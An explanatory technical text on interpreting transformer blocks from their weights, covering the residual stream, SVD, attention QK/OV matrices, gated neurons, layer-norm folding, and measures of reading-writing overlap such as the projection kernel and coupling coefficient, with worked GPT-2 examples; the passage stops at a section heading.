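# Reading a neural network block from its input and output weights

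## What does a block read and write, and how do its weights define subspaces?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely that token is to come next. There are two kinds of blocks. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as feed-forward layers) process each position on its own. Both kinds have input weights and output weights, which are learned numbers. The input weights determine which properties of the incoming vector affect the block, and the output weights determine what the block adds to that vector in response.

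We can compare a block's input and output weights because both refer to the same vector. If a neuron, the smallest unit of an MLP layer, responds to one direction in the vector's space and adds that same direction back, it amplifies the signal that activated it. A neuron that adds the opposite direction erases that signal, and one that adds an unrelated direction turns one piece of information into another. An analyst can often use the weights alone to tell these cases apart, without running the network.

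### The residual stream

Most of this work rests on a picture from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one vector that runs through the whole network, the residual stream. A block multiplies this vector by its input weights, computes something from the result, multiplies by its output weights and adds the product to the stream. "Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for these two multiplications. Since blocks only ever add, the vector at any depth is a plain sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, spells out for position i as

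x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i),

where emb(t_i) is the vector for the token itself, pos(i) a vector for its position (some models handle position elsewhere) and Δ_c(i) the contribution of component c, with c running over all earlier neurons and attention heads.

Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative. The stream does no processing, so multiplying one block's output weights by a later block's input weights gives the direct connection between them, called a virtual weight. The stream's coordinates have no built-in meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Training does make some coordinates stand out. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers commonly study, coordinates 138 and 447 have the largest typical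 values. Directions and the angles between them are still safer to study, because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has MLP neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and another hundred per dimension have yet to read from it.

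### One token through an MLP layer

Leaving normalisation aside for now, an MLP layer changes a token's vector x into

x + W_out σ(W_in x + b).

The matrix W_in turns x into one number per neuron. The bias b shifts each number, and the nonlinear activation function σ then transforms each one separately. W_out turns the resulting activations back into a vector of the stream's size. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) includes a second bias after W_out. This bias adds the same vector for every input, so it doesn't affect what follows.

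Neuron j owns one row of W_in and one column of W_out. Its activation is a_j = σ(r_j · x + b_j), where r_j is row j of W_in and the dot means the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Multiplying W_out by the list of activations gives

a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_m w_m,

where w_j is column j of W_out. The layer's output is thus a sum of fixed vectors, and the input affects only how much of each one goes in. The row r_j is the neuron's reading direction and the column w_j its writing direction.

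This made-up example uses a layer with three neurons and a three-dimensional stream. Let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let x = (2, 1, 0).

| Neuron | Reading direction | Bias | Activation | Writing direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | −4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

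The new vector is (2, 0, 2). Neuron 1 copied the first coordinate into the third. Neuron 2 set the second coordinate to zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads in trained models clear space this way. Neuron 3 computed 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and output zero, because its bias works as a threshold.

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine between the reading and writing directions is 0 for neuron 1, −1 for neuron 2 and about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, for neuron 3.

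GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function, GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Between these extremes it dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*). So when the input has a small negative component along a GELU neuron's reading direction, the neuron subtracts a little of its writing direction.

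### Subspaces, rank and the singular value decomposition

The span of a set of vectors is everything that can be reached by scaling and adding them. In the made-up layer, the reading directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a horizontal plane in three-dimensional space. The third reading direction is the sum of the other two, so it already lies in that plane and adds nothing to the span. A span is a subspace, and the number of dimensions of this one is the rank of W_in, which is two. The null space of W_in contains the vectors that give zero for every neuron. Here it is the vertical axis, so changing the third coordinate of x changes nothing in the layer. The three writing directions span all of three-dimensional space, so W_out has rank three. Neuron 1 writes along the vertical axis, where its own layer reads nothing, so only other blocks can use the result.

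With the equations above, the reading subspace is the row space of W_in (the span of its rows), and the writing subspace is the column space of W_out (the span of its columns). This holds when stream vectors are columns and the matrix is on the left, the convention Elhage and colleagues use. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats stream vectors as rows and puts the matrix on the right, as many software libraries do, so each reading direction is a column of the input matrix. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, transpose the reading matrices (swap their rows and columns) so that every direction in the stream is a column. For this reason, papers often describe both subspaces as "column spaces" of the weights. If it is unclear whether a matrix's rows or columns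 are the directions, their length can settle it, because a reading or writing direction must have as many entries as the stream has dimensions.

For a whole MLP layer, the subspace alone is rarely informative. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Unless training has arranged them in a special way, the neurons' input weight vectors span the whole stream, and so do their output weight vectors. The layer then reads from and writes to every direction, but more strongly for some directions than others.

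The singular value decomposition (SVD) measures that strength. It rewrites any matrix as a ranked list, each entry of which consists of an input direction, a non-negative number (the singular value) and an output direction. Take the two-dimensional matrix that sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its first entry has input direction (0, 1), strength 3 and output direction (1, 0); its second has input direction (1, 0), strength 1 and output direction (0, 1). In general

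M = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …,

with input directions v_k at right angles to one another, output directions u_k likewise, and strengths s_k in falling order. The rank is the number of strengths above zero. A matrix with strengths 10, 9 and 0.01 has rank three but acts almost as if it had rank two, and an analyst can keep the top two directions as its working subspace. Whether to count all directions equally or to weight them by strength is a choice on which measures of overlap differ.

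When a matrix maps the stream to the stream, each entry of the list pairs a reading direction with a writing direction. An MLP layer has no such matrix, because it applies σ between W_in and W_out. The SVD of W_in pairs directions in the stream with patterns across neurons, and the SVD of W_out pairs patterns across neurons with directions in the stream, but σ changes the patterns before W_out acts on them.

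### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that independently add their outputs to the stream. Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. W_Q turns the stream vector at the current position into a short vector called the query. W_K and W_V turn the stream vector at this and every earlier position into a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by a constant, and converts the resulting scores into positive fractions that sum to one. It uses these fractions to take a weighted sum of the values. W_O turns that sum into a vector that the head adds to the stream at the current position.

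There is no activation function between W_V and W_O or between W_Q and W_K, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair together. The head's attention scores depend on its weights only through the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K. The score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, up to a constant factor. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and which directions it writes in. Both matrices map the residual stream to itself, and the SVD of each pairs directions on its two sides. A head has three reading subspaces (for queries, keys and values) and one writing subspace.

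| Weights in GPT-2 small | Size | Directions in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| W_in (one per layer) | 3,072 × 768 | 3,072 reading directions |
| W_out (one per layer) | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 writing directions |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | 64 × 768 each | a reading subspace of at most 64 dimensions each |
| W_O (per head) | 768 × 64 | a writing subspace of at most 64 dimensions |
| QK and OV matrices (per head) | 768 × 768 each | rank at most 64 |
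| Unembedding W_U | 50,257 × 768 | one reading direction per token |

The model has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 36,864 neurons. Each of a head's subspaces takes up a twelfth of the stream's dimensions, which makes them worth comparing as subspaces. Low-dimensional intuition is misleading here because two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space need not share anything but the origin, whereas two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share at least a line, as in the drawing Yamagiwa and colleagues use to introduce their measure.

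Heads also differ from neurons in whether individual weight rows are meaningful. Wang notes that rotating the 64 internal dimensions of a head's values, and adjusting W_V and W_O to match, doesn't change the head's effect on the stream. Only the subspace and the combined matrices are therefore meaningful, not a single row of W_V by itself. In an MLP layer, σ acts on each neuron separately, which rules out such a rotation, so row j of W_in is meaningful by itself.

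### Gated neurons

Many recent models use a neuron with two reading directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve of them from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. In the common SwiGLU version the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream. Here w_gate is the gate, w_in the linear input and w_out the writing direction, and Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z), a curve much like GELU. Gemma uses GELU itself in that place.

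A gated neuron's activation is a product, so it can be strongly negative, whereas an ordinary neuron's is either positive or close to zero. If w_gate · x is 2 and w_in · x is −3, for example, the activation is about 1.76 × −3 = −5.3, and the neuron subtracts 5.3 times its writing direction. When w_gate · x is weakly negative, Swish is slightly negative too, which flips the sign of the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases of this in real models, which is a reason to avoid the common practice of treating Swish as if it were ReLU. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the sign of its writing direction is meaningful only relative to w_in.

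### Layer normalisation

Blocks apply layer normalisation to the raw stream vector before multiplying by their input weights. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation s(x), multiplies coordinate k by a learned number γ_k and adds a learned constant vector β. The rows of W_in therefore refer to this processed vector and the columns of W_out to the raw one, so comparing them without a correction would be slightly inaccurate.

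Most of LayerNorm is the same for every input, so one can move that part into the weights, which is called folding. Gurnee and colleagues multiply each column of W_in by its γ_k, move β into the bias, and then subtract each row's average from its entries. After folding, a neuron's input is the dot product of its new reading direction and the raw stream vector, divided by s(x), plus a constant. Because the averages are subtracted, no block's input depends on the stream's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so they remove that component from the writing weights as well. Some newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so this last step is unnecessary.

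The division by s(x) depends on the input, so it cannot be folded into the weights. Leaving it out matters little for a single reader, because it scales everything the reader receives at that position by the same factor. The ranking of the writers that feed the reader therefore stays the same, as Wang observes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which reads the attention heads of the image-and-text model CLIP from their weights, omits the factor because scaling does not change a direction. Over chains of several blocks the factors multiply, so the strength of a long path computed from weights is uncertain by their product.

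### From directions to tokens and features

The easiest way to interpret a direction in a 768-dimensional space is to use the model's own output step. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final stream vector. Vocabulary projection multiplies W_U by a direction d taken from the weights, which gives the amount d would raise or lower each token's logit. If "river" has the row (0, 0, 2), "bank" (0, 1, 1) and "seven" (1, 0, −1), the writing direction (0, 0, 1) scores 2, 1 and −1, so it raises the logits of "river" and "bank" and lowers that of "seven". For a neuron in the last MLP layer, these scores are its actual effect on the logits per unit of activation, apart from the final normalisation. For a neuron in an earlier layer, other blocks transform the output before it reaches W_U, and Oskin finds that the stream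 takes on token coordinates only in the last few layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French or that a verb should come next. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze count a direction as present in a vector when its dot product with the vector is well above zero.

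Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When features were often active together, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were active less often, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

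Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so a neuron that reads one feature also picks up 0.31 of its neighbour. This is called interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) applies the term to any two feature directions that are not orthogonal and treats positive dot products as the harmful case. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes the false signal as long as only one feature is active. If the features on both sides of a third are active at once, the neuron for the third picks up 0.62, which the bias does not fully cancel. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for features that seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or important features tend to get directions with less interference. Because of interference, a small non-zero dot product between a writing and a reading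 direction may be a by-product of crowding and serve no purpose.

### What weights offer without data

Researchers usually study a component by running the network on a large body of text and recording when the component is active. This takes effort, and the results depend on the text. To find neurons that behave alike in separately trained copies of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they computed running totals instead. Studying the weights doesn't require a representative dataset. Weights are fixed once training ends, and they exist for every component, including those that a given text never activates. Wang compared the writing and reading weights of about 630 million pairs of components in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and of 130 billion pairs in a model with 6.9 billion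 parameters in 11 minutes.

The result is a map of what Wang calls "the channels the weights permit", but a permitted channel may carry little signal. In Oskin's measurements, a component's contribution to predictions depends about equally on its weights and on when it is active.

Ablation can test whether a component matters by removing or freezing part of a network and measuring what changes. The simplest form sets activations to zero. Oskin kept eight components at one position of a model built like GPT-2 small and set all other neurons and attention channels there to zero, and the model still predicted the same token. Eight components chosen at random never produced that token in 115 attempts. But a component may never take the value zero in normal use, so Wang instead freezes a head at its average over a body of text. One can also ablate a subspace while leaving every component in place.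 If the columns of V are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, replacing x with x − VVᵀx deletes exactly the part of x that lies in it. Doing this for the vertical axis of the made-up layer changes the output from (2, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 0), which removes neuron 1's contribution.

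## How is the overlap between reading and writing weights measured?

In a trained MLP layer, the subspace the layer reads from and the subspace it writes to both fill the residual stream, so finding the directions they share does little to compare them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined the singular values of both weight matrices in all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Almost all are well above zero, so both matrices have full rank, apart from the direction (1, 1, …, 1) once normalisation is folded in.

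On the input side, full rank means that any change to the stream vector changes some neuron's input. On the output side, it means that for any direction v, some pattern of activations makes W_out produce exactly v. Many patterns do, because W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions of patterns that can be added without changing the output. Makelov and colleagues show that this freedom can mislead experiments that edit activations. The layer can't generate every pattern, since GELU never falls below about −0.17. The fact that a direction lies in the writing subspace is therefore very weak evidence that the layer ever writes it.

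For a single attention head, it is informative to check whether a direction lies in one of the head's subspaces, because each has at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The check becomes uninformative when enough heads are pooled, since twelve heads of 64 dimensions can fill the stream. Makelov and colleagues note that the query subspaces of all heads in the last three layers together cover it completely. They therefore used only three heads, which copy names in a sentence-completion task and whose query subspaces together have 192 dimensions. A random direction has about half its length inside a subspace of that size, since √(192/768) = 1/2. A direction that carries the order of two names in the sentence had 91% of its length in the three heads' combined subspace.

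An analyst can compare small parts, such as single neurons or heads, or weight each direction by how strongly the block reads or writes it. Existing measures combine these two approaches in different ways.

### Cosines, principal angles and the projection kernel

For one neuron, the simplest measure is the cosine between its reading direction r and its writing direction w. The cosine ignores the size of the effect, so a neuron with tiny weights can have a cosine of 1. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) therefore uses the dot product r · w, which also depends on the lengths of r and w, and calls it the pairing coordinate.

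Describing the overlap between two subspaces generally takes more than one angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. For two planes in three-dimensional space, the first principal angle is zero because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt between them. In practice, the angles can be computed without a search. If the columns of U and U′ are orthogonal unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

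Yamagiwa and colleagues condense the list into one number, the projection kernel:

PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_m = ‖UᵀU′‖_F².

Here m is the dimension of each subspace, and ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The kernel ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to m for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same orthogonal set, the kernel counts the axes they share, so two heads with ten axes in common score 10. But two heads whose 64 principal angles are all about 67 degrees also score about 10 without sharing any direction, so it helps to check the angles as well as the score.

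The kernel can't fall below 2m − d, where d is the dimension of the stream. For the two planes, this minimum is 1. When both subspaces fill the stream, m equals d, so the kernel equals d whatever the weights are, which is the full-rank problem again.

### Weighting directions by their strength

A full-rank matrix can still respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. One way to account for this is the cut-off used in *The Geometry of Learning* (2026), which keeps only the first k singular directions of the unembedding matrix, those to which the logits respond most strongly, and treats their span as the subspace that matters for prediction. This makes the subspace small enough to compare with others, but someone has to choose k, and a direction just below the cut-off is ignored completely.

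The coupling coefficient needs no cut-off. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, it is

C = ‖RW‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W‖_F).

Elhage and colleagues introduced this measure for pairs of attention heads, calling it the composition score, and Wang extended it to any writer and reader. For a neuron, the reading weights R are a single row and the writing weights W are a single column. For a whole MLP layer, R is W_in and W is W_out. For an attention head, W is the OV matrix, and R is the OV matrix for values, the QK matrix for keys, and the transpose of the QK matrix for queries. R is QK for keys, rather than W_K alone, because the head may have a key direction that none of its queries match. That direction can't affect the attention scores, and QK gives it a strength of zero.

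To see what C measures, write both matrices as ranked lists. Let R have strengths σ_k and input directions v_k, and let W have strengths s_l and output directions a_l. In the product RW, each pair (k, l) contributes a term of size σ_k s_l (v_k · a_l). The other singular vectors in these terms are orthogonal unit vectors, so the squares of the terms simply add up to ‖RW‖_F². Dividing by the two squared norms gives

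C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl,

where θ_kl is the angle between v_k and a_l, p_k is the share of R's total squared strength that lies in direction k, and q_l is the corresponding share for W. Each set of shares sums to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

A reader with strength 3 along (1, 0, 0) and strength 1 along (0, 1, 0) has shares 9/10 and 1/10. Its C² is 0.9 with a writer that writes only along (1, 0, 0), and 0.1 with one that writes only along (0, 1, 0). Both writers write entirely inside the reading plane, so checking only whether a writer lies in that plane would not distinguish them.

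C is zero exactly when RW is zero, that is, when the row space of R is orthogonal to the column space of W. It reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide up to sign. For two single directions, C is the absolute value of the cosine between them. If either matrix has a higher rank, the maximum is lower, because C² cannot exceed the largest share on either side. A head that reads 64 directions with equal strength can reach at most C² = 1/64, or C = 0.125, even with a perfectly aligned writer. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore close to the maximum for this head, though it would mean weak alignment between two neurons.

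When both sides have m directions of equal strength, C² equals PK/m². The projection kernel is thus the coupling coefficient with the differences in strength removed. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that including these differences distorts the measure. Comparing two heads involves 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions, but for most of the head pairs with the highest C, the largest 10 to 100 terms account for most of C². The two measures agree well over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but their rankings are almost unrelated among the top 3% on either measure. Wang keeps the strengths because a head barely amplifies its weak directions, so an overlap there would transmit little.

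Wang's weighting is the better measure of how much of a signal could pass, provided the signal is spread evenly over the stream. This condition is needed because the squared Frobenius norm, ‖M‖_F², is the average squared length of Mx when x varies equally and independently in every direction. Actual stream vectors favour some directions over others, so a direction with a large singular value may rarely carry any signal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this by weighting the subspaces of attention heads by data before comparing them. The differences from a baseline of random matrices weighted in the same way were very weak. Such a measure also requires a body of text.

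### How much overlap arises by chance?

The chance level of C², its average when the writer's directions are rotated at random, is exactly 1/d whatever the singular values are. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d orthogonal axes always sum to 1, and a random rotation gives them all the same average, so each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it has the same average. Wang uses this chance level to put heads and neurons on one scale. In GPT-2 small it is 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

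The spread of individual scores around this average does depend on the singular values. For two random directions, the squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. In three dimensions, this makes every absolute cosine between 0 and 1 equally likely, so one random pair in five exceeds 0.8. In 768 dimensions, only about two pairs in a hundred million exceed 0.2. But GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in which one could write to the other, so chance alone would put about 14 pairs above 0.2, and the largest cosine would typically be about 0.22. The expected number of pairs above 0.23 is 0.07.

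When each side has several directions, there is no simple formula for the whole distribution, but Wang gives its variance exactly:

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σp_k² − 1/d) × (Σq_l² − 1/d).

The sums are large when the strength is concentrated in few directions and small when it is spread out. For two single directions in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of C² is 1.4 times its average. For two heads with 64 equal strengths each, it is 2% of the average, because the many angles average out. By the same calculation, the projection kernel of two random head subspaces averages 64²/768, or 5.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Two heads that share one direction exactly and are otherwise random would score about 6.2, nearly eight standard deviations above the random average.

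Subtracting 1/d from a score and dividing by this standard deviation gives its z-score. For heads, z-scores can show that a pair overlaps less than expected by chance, as well as more. In an example from GPT-2 small, a perfectly orthogonal pair would have a z-score of −36. For two neurons, the lowest possible z-score is about −0.7, because C² can't go below zero and is already close to zero for a random pair. A cosine of zero between two neurons is therefore no evidence that training kept them apart.

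Wang wants C to detect a preference for particular directions, so a low value can mean that little passes between two components or that everything does. If reader and writer are both the identity matrix, for example, everything the writer adds reaches the reader, but C² is 1/d, the chance level, because the identity has no preferred direction. Wang chose the denominator with this case in mind, because another standard normalisation would give the pair the maximum score.

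Random rotation is also an easy baseline for trained weights to exceed. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the scores between pairs of heads are at least two standard deviations above it. Wang therefore picks out exceptional connections using a second baseline, which is the typical score of trained pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues urge similar caution about the projection kernel. Even the closest to random of their 16 pairings of weight types has a spread that visibly differs from the theoretical spread.

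### Two neurons with the same subspaces

The subspace measures don't show what an individual neuron does. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons in a three-dimensional stream. Neuron A reads (1, 0, 0) and writes (0.8, 0.6, 0). Neuron B reads (0, 1, 0) and writes (0, −1, 0).

The reading directions span the horizontal plane, and so do the writing directions. Both principal angles are zero and the projection kernel is 2, its maximum. For the coupling coefficient, multiply W_in by W_out, which gives the dot product of each reading direction with each writing direction:

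| | Written by A | Written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Read by A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Read by B | 0.6 | −1 |

The squared entries sum to 0.64 + 0.36 + 1 = 2. The squared norms of W_in and W_out are 2 each, so C² = 2/4 = 0.5. This is the maximum for a reader with two equal strengths.

The overlap is complete by these measures, even though A strengthens the direction it reads (cosine 0.8) while B, if its activation equals its input, erases the direction it reads (cosine −1). The projection kernel and C depend only on squared cosines, so reversing the sign of B's writing vector would make B amplify that direction without changing either measure.

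Suppose A and B now exchange writing vectors. A reads (1, 0, 0) and writes (0, −1, 0), which is at right angles to it. B reads (0, 1, 0) and writes (0.8, 0.6, 0), so its cosine is 0.6. Neither now erases the direction it reads. The exchange only swaps the two columns of the table above, so the sum of the squares is still 2 and C² is still 0.5. Oh and colleagues point out that reading and writing vectors are paired only by their shared index. Any quantity computed from one set alone, such as the vectors' lengths or the singular values of their matrix, stays the same under every re-pairing. C combines the two sets, but it compares every reading vector with every writing vector equally, so it loses the pairing as well as the sign.

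### Multiplying the matrices in the other order

The product W_out W_in preserves both. It is the sum, over all neurons, of each writing vector times its own reading vector, w_j r_jᵀ. For the original layer it is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix maps the stream to itself, so it can have eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The factor by which it scales each one is the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 0.8 for the direction (3, 1, 0), −1 for (0, 1, 0) and 0 for the vertical axis. If the layer were linear, adding its output to the stream would scale these directions by 1.8, 0 and 1. Exchanging the writing vectors changes two of the eigenvalues to the complex numbers 0.3 ± 0.84i. The matrix then turns every direction in the plane, so the layer's effect includes a rotation.

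The matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals both the sum of its eigenvalues and the sum of the neurons' own dot products r_j · w_j. The trace is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 before the exchange and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 after it. Amplifiers and erasers can cancel in this sum, so the trace can be near zero even when there are strong neurons of both kinds.

Oh and colleagues also compare a matrix J of this kind with its own transpose. They multiply the entries of J by the matching entries of Jᵀ, add up the products and divide by ‖J‖_F². The result is 1 if J is symmetric and −1 if transposing it reverses every sign. For a single neuron it equals the squared cosine, so it doesn't distinguish an amplifier from an eraser, but for a layer it depends on which input weights are paired with which output weights.

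| Measure | Original pairing | Writing vectors exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cosine of B | −1 | 0.6 |
| Projection kernel | 2 | 2 |
| C² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues of W_out W_in | 0.8, −1, 0 | 0.3 ± 0.84i, 0 |
| Trace of W_out W_in | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Comparison with the transpose | 0.82 | −0.62 |

Oh and colleagues use a different chance level. They keep all of a trained layer's reading and writing vectors, shuffle which belongs with which 999 times, and check whether the real pairing stands out from the shuffled ones. This takes both sets of vectors as given and tests only their pairing, whereas a random rotation tests whether the two sets of directions are aligned at all.

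The product W_out W_in leaves out the activation function, so its predictions can differ from what the layer does. Suppose A and B use ReLU and have no bias. At x = (1, 1, 0), both are active and the new stream vector is (1.8, 0.6, 0), as the product predicts. At (−1, −1, 0), neither is active, so the layer leaves the stream vector unchanged, but the product predicts (−1.8, −0.6, 0). At (1, −1, 0), only A is active, so B does not do the erasing that the product predicts.

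Calculus gives the exact version for small changes. If one nudges x slightly, the layer's output changes by the nudge multiplied by the Jacobian,

J = Σ σ′(z_j) w_j r_jᵀ,

where z_j is neuron j's input and σ′(z_j) the slope of the activation function there. W_out W_in is the Jacobian with every slope set to 1. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so at each input the true Jacobian keeps the active neurons and drops the rest. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, which means that a neuron with a moderately negative input responds in reverse. Oh and colleagues averaged the slopes over sample inputs in the GELU models they trained and found a positive average for nearly every neuron. Under that condition the sign of r_j · w_j in the weights is also the sign of the neuron's average effect, apart from a correction for normalisation. Gated neurons offer less assurance, because a gate that is usually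 closed can have a negative average, which reverses the sign that w_in and w_out suggest.

### Editing within a block, communication between blocks

B does not receive A's output, even though the table of dot products has an entry of 0.6 for what A writes and B reads. Both neurons compute their activations from the same incoming vector, and the layer adds their outputs afterwards. At x = (1, 1, 0), B's input is 1, so B subtracts 1 from the second coordinate, and the 0.6 that A adds there remains.

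A block can't read its own output in the same pass, so overlap between its reading and writing weights means that it edits the directions it responds to, and later blocks read the result. In this example, a neuron in the next MLP layer that reads (0, 1, 0) gets an input of 0.6. The original signal of 1 is gone, and the 0.6 carries information that A supplied about the first coordinate.

Overlap between an earlier block's writing weights and a later block's reading weights means that the two may communicate. Here the entries of RW are the virtual weights, and C summarises their size relative to the weights on both sides. The comparison makes sense only if the writing block comes before the reading block. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, which give 66 × 12 × 12 = 9,504 pairs of heads and 66 × 3,072² = 622,854,144 pairs of neurons. Within each layer, attention comes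 first, so a head in layer 5 can pass information to a neuron in layer 5, but that neuron can only reach heads from layer 6 onwards. Some other models compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same vector, so neither can read the other's output within a layer.

Even comparing an attention head's reading weights with its own writing weights means something slightly different, because a head can read at one position and write at another. A head that writes the direction it reads copies information between tokens. It edits the vector it read only to the extent that it attends to its own position.

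### Which changes to the weights affect the measures?

Different weights can produce identical behaviour, and a good measure should give them the same score. The table shows how several changes affect an MLP layer, with normalisation already folded in.

| Change to the weights | Behaviour | Cosine of each neuron | Subspaces and projection kernel | C for the whole layer | W_out W_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
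| Renumber the neurons, with their biases | same | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate the stream for every block | same | same | same | same | same eigenvalues |
| Double one ReLU neuron's reading weights and bias, halve its writing weights | same | same | same | changes | same |
| Re-pair the writing vectors | changes | changes | same | same | changes |
| Reverse one writing vector | changes | sign reverses | same | same | changes |
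| Double all of W_out | changes | same | same | same | doubles |

The third row shows a weakness of C. If neuron A's reading vector is doubled to (2, 0, 0) and its writing vector is halved to (0.4, 0.3, 0), a ReLU layer computes exactly what it did before, but C² drops from 0.5 to 0.28 because A now makes up four fifths of the reading strength and one fifth of the writing strength. This exchange isn't exact for GELU, but it is for gated neurons, where doubling w_in and halving w_out doesn't change the output. Comparing neurons one pair at a time, as Wang does, avoids the problem. For heads, using the combined OV and QK matrices avoids it, because doubling W_V and halving W_O doesn't change their product.

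Stretching the stream affects all the measures based on angles. Suppose a writer writes (1, 1) and a reader reads (1, 0), so the squared cosine is 0.5. If the stream's second coordinate is doubled everywhere and the corresponding reading weights are halved, the writer writes (1, 2) and the reader still reads (1, 0). Their dot product is still 1, but the squared cosine falls to 0.2. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise this kind of dependence as an objection to the coupling coefficient, but it also applies to principal angles and the projection kernel. Only the dot products stay the same, so those that are zero remain zero.

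In a real transformer, one cannot stretch the stream freely, because layer normalisation divides by s(x), which depends on the vector's length. The learned factors γ_k still apply such a stretch between the stream and the reading weights, so the measured overlap depends on whether one first folds them into the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this folding substantially changes the coupling coefficients of GPT-2 small. Wang computes every coefficient after folding, while the main results of Yamagiwa and colleagues use the original weights, so scores from the two works are not directly comparable, even for the same pair of heads.

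## What does the angle between a neuron's reading and writing weights show?

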